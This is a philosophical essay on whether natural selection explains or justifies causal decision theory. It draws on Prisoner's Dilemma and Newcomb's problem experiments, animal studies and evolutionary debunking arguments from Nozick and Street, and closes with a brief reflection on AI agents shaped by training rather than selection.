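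Okasha and Martens separate Hamilton's rule from claims about animals' goals. Biologists can make the rule hold exactly in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma by redefining b and c as average effects across the population, but these averages change as cooperators become more or less common. A goal that changed with them would be trivial to find, because we could always adjust it to match the animals' behaviour. So Okasha and Martens think we have to work out case by case whether animals will behave as if they had a fixed goal, and what that goal is. They leave open whether *homo moralis* fits models with more partners, more complicated inheritance or an r that changes over time. Paternotte argues that goals which depend on relatedness can't be fully generalised.

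So if the biologist sees an ape fail to maximise its own payoff plus r times its partner's, she can't conclude that it is badly adapted or that it doesn't decide causally.

### Letting players see the other's move

Telling a player what the other has already done separates beliefs from preferences. Once an evidential agent knows its partner's move, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move, but an agent that cares about its partner still cares after learning the move. The table applies this test to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game at r = 0.6.

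| | Doesn't know the partner's move | Knows the partner cooperated | Knows the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, follows EDT | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Adds 0.6 of the partner's payoff, follows CDT | Cooperates unless it's more than 7/8 sure the partner will | Defects | Cooperates |
| *Homo moralis*, follows CDT | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Selfish, follows CDT | Defects | Defects | Defects |

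In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment with this structure. Eighty Princeton students played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas for real money, each against a new opponent. In some rounds they learned the other player's choice before making their own. They defected 97% of the time when the other had defected and 84% of the time when the other had cooperated, but only 63% of the time when they didn't know.

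This looks like the top row of the table. Someone who would defect either way, and whose choice can't affect the other player, seems to have no reason to cooperate just because she doesn't know which case she is in. But in a quarter of the sets of three matching games, a student defected in both cases when she knew which one she was in, and cooperated when she didn't.

But Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern where EDT can't explain it. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those who imagined passing, 54% would buy it, and so would 57% of those who imagined failing. Only 32% would buy it if they didn't yet know the result. Buying a holiday isn't evidence about an exam that is already over. The students seem to have wanted a reason for going, such as celebrating or recovering, and had neither while they were waiting.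 Not knowing the other player's move may likewise stop people from thinking through what they would do in each case.

Shafir and Tversky also suggested that people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", acting as if their choice could influence the other player's while knowing that it can't. A defender of CDT would describe EDT in similar terms.

Later experiments have found the pattern less consistently. Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer collected the following defection rates in 2009. Some are averages over several versions of the game.

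| Experiment | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Croson, 1999 | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| Li and Taplin, 2002 | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 91% | 84% | 66% |

In all four, people defected least when they didn't know the other's move. In Rachel Croson's experiment, though, they defected almost as rarely when they knew the other had cooperated. About two thirds of her subjects returned cooperation and about two thirds punished defection, which no row of the earlier table predicts. Many people reciprocate, so a test that assumes they are either selfish or unconditionally generous can easily misidentify their decision theory.

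Identical twins would be useful subjects because their choices should be unusually good evidence about each other. Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger reported in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in a repeated game, cooperating now can cause the other twin to cooperate later, so a selfish causal agent may cooperate too. A better test would be a single round in which some twins learn the other's move before choosing. If identical twins cooperated only when they didn't know the other's move, their cooperation would be hard to explain by affection.

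### Newcomb's problem in practice

At the end of their experiment, Shafir and Tversky gave 40 of the students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. The students read that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one. They also read that, so far, 92% of people who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. By EDT's formula, one-boxing was worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Of the students, 65% took only the uncertain box.

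Most of these students had defected when they knew the other player's move, so it seems unlikely that they were following a consistent theory in which only causal effects matter. But one-boxing isn't always a sign of evidential reasoning, because a student who suspected that the computer would fill the box after she chose had a good causal reason to take only one box.

Survey results are also mixed. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009 and 2020, and let them give other answers or none. In 2016, *The Guardian* put the problem to its readers, and more than 31,000 voted.

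| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky's students, 1992 | 65% | 35% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | 54% | 46% |
| Philosophers, 2009 | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% |
| Specialists in decision theory, 2009 | 26% | 61% |

The newspaper's voters chose to take part, and there were only about thirty specialists, so small differences between the rows mean little. The specialists do stand out, but they may two-box because they have studied the arguments for CDT, or people who already find two-boxing obvious may be more likely to become decision theorists. Either way, their answers would be weak evidence of how everyone else evolved to decide.

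### Signs, causes and cold water

Cases like Cheryl's bananas are much more common than cases involving predictors, and people seem to reason causally in them. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments. One scenario described a finding that 82 of 100 men who helped with the housework were in good health, compared with 32 of 100 who didn't. A friend worried about his health wanted to know whether to start helping.

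In one of Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments, some participants read that housework provides daily exercise. Others read that men who care about equality also tend to care about their health, so they help at home and eat better. Both groups saw the same statistics on housework and health, but participants were more likely to recommend housework when it was a cause of good health than when it was only a sign of it. In the last two experiments, Hagmayer and Sloman compared choices with interventions directly and found that participants treated the two similarly.

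These results fit Sloman and Hagmayer's earlier proposal, in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. They also count against the crudest form of EDT, in which every correlation is a reason to act. But they don't show whether people follow CDT or a more careful EDT, because an evidential agent that regards its own choice as an intervention will usually ignore the correlation too.

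Stern warns in *The Chances of Choices* that this agreement can fail if the agent has "exotic evidence" about things that its choice will affect. Suppose the friend somehow learned in advance how healthy he would be next year. If both housework and good eating improve his health, his decision about housework could then be evidence about how well he eats, even if he made it freely. Schwarz raises a more basic worry, that a genuine choice may not always be an intervention in the technical sense. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor seems to rely on the usual causes of the agent's choice, which an intervention would override. So people's belief that they are intervening could be mistaken in just the cases where EDT and CDT disagree.

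People also sometimes act to get a sign of a good outcome rather than to cause it. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it, before and after exercise. Between the two tests, the students heard that there were two types of heart, one associated with a longer and healthier life. Some heard that people with the healthy type could tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. Tolerating the water for longer can't change someone's heart type, but the students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart.

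Only nine of the students admitted trying to change their time. Two of these nine concluded they had a healthy heart, compared with 20 of the 29 who denied trying. So the good news mainly reassured students who didn't think they had produced it. A consistent evidential agent with full knowledge of its own motives would see that a deliberately prolonged time was no longer good evidence about its heart, and would take its arm out. The students' behaviour looks more like self-deception than EDT. Some might also have wanted to impress the experimenters by seeming healthy, which is a causal reason to change their time.

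Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer studied this kind of self-deception again in 2010, with a task in which people tracked dots on a screen. They told some participants that working fast was a sign of high intelligence, and others that it was a sign of low intelligence. Participants adjusted their speed to get the flattering result only when the feedback on their performance was vague. With precise feedback, they presumably found it harder to believe that they weren't adjusting their speed on purpose.

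In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, students imagined that they supported one of two equally large parties in an election. Those who read that the outcome depended on turnout among the parties' supporters were more willing to vote than those who read that it depended on voters who belonged to neither party. One vote has almost the same effect in both cases, but only the first case makes a supporter's decision to vote a sign of what millions of similar people will do. This result comes closer to evidential reasoning than the cold-water result, because noticing why you are voting doesn't destroy the evidence that people like you will vote for the same reason.

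### Rats and levers

In 2006, Aaron Blaisdell, Kosuke Sawa and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish what they cause from what they only observe. If rats do, the ability is less likely to depend on language or schooling. The rats learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. When they later heard the tone, they looked for the sugar water, as if they had inferred that the light had come on.

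The experimenters then gave some of the rats a lever that produced the tone. If a rat makes the tone itself, the tone is no longer evidence of the light, just as Cheryl's banana is no longer evidence of a deficiency if a coin toss settles her breakfast. These rats looked for sugar water less often than those that only heard the tone. Another group had learned that the tone came first, then the light, then the sugar water, so producing the tone should also produce the light and the sugar water. Rats in this group searched about as often whether they had pressed the lever or only heard the tone.

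Dominic Dwyer and colleagues argued in 2009 that the rats weren't reasoning about causes. A rat that is pressing a lever has less time to search for food, which would explain a general drop in searching after a lever press. It wouldn't by itself explain why pressing reduced searching in one group and not the other, so the dispute depends largely on how reliable the difference between the groups is. Blaisdell's own laboratory reported in 2008 that rats treated their actions differently from other events that came just before the tone.

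Even on the most generous reading, this experiment doesn't test CDT. The rats seem to have drawn a sensible conclusion from having pressed the lever, but they didn't press it to get food or avoid losing it. An evidential agent that knew it had intervened would draw the same conclusion.

Leicester (2012), in *Counterfactuals, Belief, and Inquiry by Thought Experiment*, suggests how such abilities could exist without counterfactual thought. Thirsty cattle that find one gate to their water closed walk along the fence to the next, trying the alternatives instead of imagining them. Leicester conjectures that human counterfactual thinking evolved from this kind of trial and error, because it is often better to test a solution in the head first, and that it may be unique to humans. If it is unique to humans, most animals that behave as if they decide causally don't compare imagined outcomes. However,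 comparing the behaviour of cattle and people can't establish which ability evolved from the other.

### Inherited, learned or taught

The strong form of the descriptive claim is true only if causal deciders are common because animals inherited a causal procedure, or at least a tendency to develop one. Experiments on students can't show this, because students have spent two decades learning about causes.

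Young children provide better evidence. Laura Schulz, Alison Gopnik and Clark Glymour reported in 2007 that preschool children could work out how the gears in a toy affected each other by seeing what happened when someone removed one. Children of that age have had no lessons in causal inference, but they have spent several years pushing, dropping and pulling things, so they could have learned from experience that acting differs from watching. Selection may have given them a causal procedure, or only a strong general ability to learn one. The same two explanations could account for the rats' behaviour.

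Studies of twins can show whether genes contribute to differences in behaviour. In 2008, David Cesarini and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in Sweden and the United States, using a game in which one player decides how much money to trust another with. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for between 10% and 20% of the variation in how people played. But the genes might affect how much people like others, how they feel about risk or how they reason, so this isn't evidence that a decision procedure is heritable.

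Education may also affect how people choose. In 1993 the economist Robert Frank and colleagues found that economics students defected in about 60% of their Prisoner's Dilemmas, and other students in about 39%. Economics courses teach that defecting is the dominant choice, which may explain the difference, but they may also attract people who would have defected anyway. The results give some support to both explanations.

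The strongest candidate for an inherited contribution is therefore the broad ability to treat one's own acts as interventions, which seems to appear early in children and may also appear in rats. But a careful follower of EDT needs this ability as much as a follower of CDT does. People disagree about the problems that separate the two theories, and the same person often gives inconsistent answers. We would expect roughly this if our ancestors rarely met anything like Newcomb's predictor and were guided by affection, rather than a theory of choice, in dealing with relatives.

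## Whether being selected is a reason to follow a decision theory

The evidence that humans decide causally is mixed, but suppose it were clear, and that natural selection had made us causal deciders. A woman facing Newcomb's two boxes learns this from a biologist. She now understands why she feels drawn to taking both boxes, but she hasn't learned whether she should.

Head lice have replicated very well too, and so have male lions that kill other males' cubs. Nobody thinks this is a reason to copy them. To get from "causal deciders became common" to "I should decide causally", the woman needs another premise. There are three obvious candidates:

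- Selection keeps procedures that work, so a procedure that has survived it is probably reliable.
- Deciding rationally just means deciding in the way that selection favours.
- Nobody can justify a decision theory, so the most we can ask for is an explanation of why we follow one.

### Selection as a test of reliability

Robert Nozick, who had introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, defended a version of the reliability premise in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Kant had held that the world as we know it conforms to our minds. According to the University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, Nozick argued the reverse, that reason conforms to the world, because animals whose reasoning fitted the facts left more descendants. Such an explanation is vindicating, meaning that learning it should make us more confident in the belief or habit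 it explains.

Nozick claimed only that the assumptions we inherited are "true enough". He compared them to Euclidean geometry, which seems self-evident even though space isn't exactly Euclidean, because its errors were too small to matter to our ancestors. He suggested that the feeling of self-evidence may have been useful too, because it makes inference quicker.

Dominance reasoning seems just as obvious. Reviewing Nozick's *The Nature of Rationality* in the London Review of Books, Ian Hacking remarks that most readers will call the principle behind it self-evident. If Nozick was right about where such feelings come from, the woman's sense that two-boxing is obviously better shows at most that dominance reasoning served her ancestors well in the situations they usually faced, few of which included an accurate predictor. The principle would feel equally obvious whether it was exactly true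 in Newcomb's problem or failed there, as Euclidean geometry does near a star.

In *Evolution and Self Evidence*, Robinson (1996) doubts that selection explains the feeling at all. An animal that repeats whatever has worked before will do well whether or not it believes in induction, so the belief is an "afterthought" as far as fitness goes. He thinks it probably comes from the mechanisms that fit our language to our behaviour.

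Natural selection depended on whether apes ate their bananas, not on whether they had the right theory about why. If CDT is our attempt to put inherited behaviour into words, then applying it to cases our ancestors never met is an extrapolation, and their success is little evidence that the extrapolation is sound.

### Changed environments

An inherited decision procedure could go wrong if the problems people face have changed since it evolved. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years that was the sea, but on a beach with hotels it may be a lit car park.

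Suppose a causal procedure leaves its users 1 unit better off on average than a rival procedure in each ordinary decision, and 100 units worse off in each Newcomb-like one. Over 10,000 decisions, if one in 10,000 is Newcomb-like, its users gain 9,999 units and lose 100, so the procedure spreads. If one in 50 is Newcomb-like, they gain 9,800 and lose 20,000. The procedure has an advantage only if fewer than one decision in 101 is Newcomb-like.

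A defender of the reliability premise can answer that selection didn't give us a fixed reflex like the turtles'. Publishers Weekly's *The Nature of Rationality*, another review of Nozick's book, describes his view of rationality as an adaptation to a world that changes irregularly. A capacity that evolved to cope with change should cope with some new changes. This is a good reason to trust our ability to learn what causes what, since people have used it to understand bacteria and electricity, which our distant ancestors didn't know about.

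A decision procedure's average record over ordinary decisions is less useful to the woman in front of the boxes. She may already understand perfectly how the predictor works, and she knows that her problem is one of the rare ones, where a procedure that usually does well may still fail.

She also has to decide what it means for a procedure to "work". Two-boxing works better if we ask what she would win with the boxes as they are, but one-boxing works better if we ask what people who choose as she does usually win. The number of offspring our ancestors had doesn't settle which question she should ask. The reliability premise therefore still depends on a claim about what would work, and that claim depends on a decision theory. A record of births can't even show that deciding causally worked for her ancestors, because causal deciders might have spread due to a linked gene that helped them reproduce.

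### Leaving offspring and getting what one wants

Natural selection favors a decision procedure when the people who use it have more offspring, but a woman may want to write novels and have no children. Her aims can therefore conflict with the spread of her genes even when the environment hasn't changed.

In the example of the insects that laid their eggs in a valley or on a hillside, selection favoured a type whose members sometimes chose the hillside, though an insect that cared only about its own eggs would always choose the valley. If people had inherited a similar habit of sometimes betting on the less likely outcome, its evolutionary success would be no reason for a gambler to keep it. Psychologists also debate the difference between what selection favours and what serves an individual's goals. The chapter *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals* (2003) argues that evolutionary psychology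 misconceives human rationality.

The two standards often agree, because knowledge of causes is useful for almost any aim. Someone who can tell which ice will hold her weight can cross a lake to hunt or to visit a library. Nozick similarly wrote that we can use reason for purposes other than those it evolved for. But this is a reason to value the ability to predict the effects of acts, which a careful follower of EDT needs too.

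A surviving procedure may also be far from the best one. Selection proceeds by small steps, and each step has to help at the time. A procedure that would serve everyone better may never arise if the first animals to have it do badly, as the first cooperator among defectors would. Nozick discussed the same problem for institutions. Slavery lasted for a long time, so it must have passed some tests, but he denied that its survival settles whether a society should keep it. He thought a society could reach a local optimum, which no small change would improve, and still be far from the best arrangement.

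In the London Review of Books, Hacking nevertheless complained that Nozick's book ends complacently, by tracing roughly the society we have now back to biology. Given the discussion of slavery, the charge seems a little unfair to Nozick, though it would be fair to anyone who thought that surviving was enough to recommend something.

### Rationality as whatever selection favours

William Cooper's derivation of decision theory from population biology suggests a way to avoid these problems. If "rational" means "favoured by selection", nobody has to show that selection is a reliable guide to some other standard.

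However, the definition has strange results when false beliefs are useful. Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a snake. An ape loses 1 unit of fitness by jumping away, and 100 by staying put if there is a snake, or 5 on average. One ape believes there is a snake at every rustle and jumps. Another correctly estimates the chance at 5%, compares the expected losses and jumps too. Both apes jump, so selection can't favour either for its behaviour. But if the comparison takes time or energy, selection favours the first ape, whose belief is wrong nineteen times out of twenty. Cooper's definition would then make the first ape the more rational one.

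Nozick also thought evolution might favour excessive caution, but he didn't conclude that this makes such caution rational. The University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality* explains that he required a rational belief to be both reliable and based on reasons. A belief that merely helps its owner survive may not be based on reasons.

The definition also makes the rationality of an act depend on how common that act is in the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with assortment of 0.4, for example, selection favours cooperating only while cooperators are less than a third of the population. An ape's cooperation could therefore become irrational because a few more cooperators were born on the other side of the forest. And where animals meet others of their own type often enough, selection always favours cooperating, which selfish causal deciders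 never do. Someone who adopts this definition to defend CDT may therefore have to abandon CDT.

Defining rationality as what selection favours also requires saying what "favoured" means. If it means that a type actually left more offspring, then a type could count as rational because lightning happened to spare it. If it means that a type would be expected to leave more, then applying the definition requires first working out how well different procedures would do, and for whom.

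The woman with the boxes could accept the definition and still see no reason to be rational in this sense, especially if she doesn't want children. Two opposed accounts of means and ends support her. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard argues that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless other principles require us to adopt certain ends. A defender of the definition would therefore have to show that leaving offspring is an end we ought to have. Stephen Finlay suggests in *Against All Reason?* that there is no general norm of reason that requires us to take the means to our ends, because no version of it is both reasonable to expect of people and possible to violate. He thinks each requirement comes from a particular desire. On this view, if the woman doesn't want descendants, an act's giving her more of them isn't by itself a reason to do it.

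### Debunking what evolution explains

Learning where a belief came from can also make us less confident in it. If a man finds out that only hypnosis made him believe his horse will win, he should stop relying on the belief until he has better evidence. Such explanations are called debunking explanations. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution in this way against the view that some things are good, or some acts right, independently of anyone's attitudes.

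Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. We think we have special duties to our own children, for instance, and it's easy to see why ancestors with the opposite view left few descendants. Realists, who believe in independent truths about value, then have two options:

1. They can deny that selection had anything to do with those truths. But then selection has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat. A boat left to drift might land in Bermuda, but only by luck, so our values are probably mostly wrong.
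2. They can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that just as cheetahs evolved speed, humans evolved the ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this a tracking account.

Street rejects the tracking account because there is a simpler explanation. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This also explains why we tend to judge that outsiders matter less than members of our own group, which many people now think is a mistake. If they are right, the tracking account can't explain that judgement by its truth.

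The argument doesn't apply to beliefs about fires and predators. To explain why it helped our ancestors to notice fires, we have to mention that fires existed and could burn them. In such cases, Street accepts that selection favored true beliefs.

Means-end reasoning combines beliefs of both kinds. "Digging here will turn up voles" is like a belief about fire. A fox that gets it wrong goes hungry, so the vindicating explanation works well. "If I want voles, the fact that digging will turn them up is a reason to dig" is more like a judgement about what we owe our children. Foxes that behaved as if it were true got more voles, and we can explain this without assuming any truths about reasons.

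One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about all the facts, including how the predictor works and what is probably in the boxes. They disagree about whether an act's being a sign of the million is a reason to do it. Nozick's vindication therefore supports the beliefs they share, while Street's challenge applies to the judgements that divide them. That challenge gives neither side an advantage, because the intuition behind one-boxing also has an evolutionary history.

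### Can critics of the debunking argument rescue causal decision theory?

Several philosophers think Street's argument fails. Hofmann (2018), in *Evolution and Ethics*, objects that its simplest version confuses the evolutionary process that influenced our attitudes with the cognitive system that generates them. A company may design a calculator purely to make money, but the calculator can still add correctly. Similarly, selection for offspring might have produced a mind that is good at recognising reasons.

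But we can check a calculator by counting, and we seem to have no separate way to check our judgements about reasons. Street thinks that when we reflect, we can only test some of these judgements against others that evolution has also influenced. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that reflection about morality isn't free of evolution's influence. This circularity is similar to the one Leong found in counterfactuals.

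*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the option that Street considers hopeless, arguing that the main objections to tracking accounts of morality are flawed. Even if Artiga is right, a defender of CDT would need a tracking account of the specific claim that effects give us reasons and mere signs don't. Selection could have tracked this only if ancestors who got it wrong regularly did worse. An ape that avoided harmless bananas would do worse, but EDT also counts this as a mistake, one that comes from misapplying its formula. The cases where the theories do disagree were either rare or, like meetings between relatives, often rewarded cooperation.

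Nozick came to doubt direct insight. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, in his last book, *Invariances*, he denied on evolutionary grounds that we "just know" that people have rights, or directly see that the two sides of a contradiction can't both be true. A philosopher can therefore use evolution both to vindicate our ordinary reasoning and to debunk the claim that we have a special faculty for seeing why it must be correct.

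### Reasons that depend on our attitudes

Street's own solution is to give up realism. If what is valuable depends on what we value, then it's no coincidence that evolution led us to value some of the right things. We can still make mistakes, because a judgement may not survive being tested against our other judgements. On this view, the woman should follow CDT if it would survive her reflection. Natural selection matters only because it supplied some of the judgements she starts with.

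In a 2009 paper, Street extended the argument to reasons for belief. She defined realism there as the view that an agent can have reasons that don't follow, "as a logical or instrumental matter", from her values and the ordinary facts. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard University class handout that examines the extended argument critically, raises the question of why following as an instrumental matter isn't itself a matter of norms.

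Decision theory shows why this is a good question. The woman values money and knows the facts, but CDT and EDT disagree about whether it follows, as an instrumental matter, that she should take one box. Street's definition therefore can't settle the dispute. If the connection between ends and means also depends on our attitudes, two people who reflect equally carefully could end up with different decision theories without either being wrong.

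Street's 2009 paper also contains an idea that might give means-end reasoning more protection than moral belief has. If Ben says there is intelligent life on the moon, but counts only amusing considerations as reasons for or against saying so, Street thinks he doesn't really believe it, because believing something involves treating evidence of its truth as relevant. Likewise, if someone claims to want voles but is never moved at all by the thought that digging would get them, they arguably don't want voles. If so, nobody who has aims could do without means-end reasoning altogether, whatever its origins. Someone who gave it up to avoid mistakes would still be using it. But one-boxers obviously want the million, so this argument protects means-end reasoning in general but not CDT in particular.

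### Asking only for an explanation

Perhaps the woman should stop looking for a justification. Nozick thought evolution had built into us several assumptions that philosophers have failed to justify, including that the future will resemble the past, that other people have minds and that we should be rational. Creatures who worried too much about these assumptions left fewer descendants. Reason didn't evolve to justify them, so we shouldn't be surprised that it hasn't yet.

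Nozick was also suspicious of the demand for a justification that nobody could escape. In *Robert Nozick's Final Interview*, he told Julian Sanchez that no one has produced ethical principles that bind us in every possible situation, or met the comparable demand outside ethics. But when Sanchez said that we don't want ethical conclusions to be merely interesting facts, Nozick agreed and said he was looking for something more binding.

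The woman has a more practical reason for wanting more than an explanation of why causal deciders became common. She has to choose between taking one box and taking both, and the explanation is equally true whichever she chooses. If she treats it as a reason to take both, she is again assuming that selection is reliable or that it defines rationality. If she doesn't, she still has to decide on some other basis.

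The premise is also too pessimistic if it means that no decision procedure can be criticised. We may be unable to justify means-end reasoning to someone who rejects it completely, but we can still show a smuggler that the speedboat is safer than the dinghy. Most people who ask for a reason want this kind of help.

Explanations of our abilities may also rely on the means-end reasoning they were supposed to replace. *Practical Nihilism* points out that describing what our cognitive equipment is for surely depends on our grasp of such reasoning. A biologist who says that causal reasoning evolved to help animals find food is describing it as a means to an end. She could avoid this by reporting only how many offspring each animal had, but that wouldn't explain what the reasoning did for them.

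### What Leong wants from a descriptive account

In the discussion of his prize announcement, Leong said that his ultimate interest is normative, because the whole point of studying counterfactuals is to work out what we should do. He is interested in descriptive theories to the extent that they help with that.

Leong thinks people's intuitions about counterfactuals can show which habits of thought we inherited. We can't observe most of our evolutionary past, but these intuitions may provide clues to what worked in it. He compares this to finding a set of dog-recognising programs after humans have died out. Someone who didn't know what a dog was could learn a lot from the programs, though some of the programs' behaviour would reflect only their flaws. Leong considers ordinary people's intuitions important here because experts are more likely to discard any that conflict with their theories.

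Leong adds that it may be impossible to talk about habits "working well" without using counterfactuals. So for him, the descriptive account contributes to a circular justification but doesn't replace it.

A commenter doubted that the material would be very useful. The commenter would attribute a bad choice in Newcomb's problem to the person's life history or to how someone explained the problem, and wouldn't expect it to reveal anything deep about counterfactuals. The experiments on students give this doubt some support, since many students seem to have chosen differently only because they hadn't thought each case through. Intuitions can still be useful evidence if we know enough about what produced them to tell which are mistaken and which are informative.

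### Agents that face no selection

Ebtekar would base rationality on an idealised form of selection, but asked whether the word "rationality" would still mean anything for a superintelligent AI too powerful to face selective pressure.

Suppose an AI has no rivals, will never be replaced and wants only to keep a lake clean. If it pours in a chemical that it knows will cloud the water, it has chosen badly, even though the mistake doesn't affect how many copies of it exist. We can therefore criticise its choices by its own aims without mentioning selection. This suggests that selection doesn't make choices rational, even for animals that do face it.

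Ebtekar also wondered whether the training that produces the AI could take selection's place. Training resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever earns a high score. But people choose the scoring rule and the situations in which the AI is scored. An overseer will train an AI to one-box if they award points by EDT's formula, and to two-box if they use CDT's. Training can explain why the AI decides as it does, but the people who chose the scoring rule would still need a reason for preferring one theory to the other.
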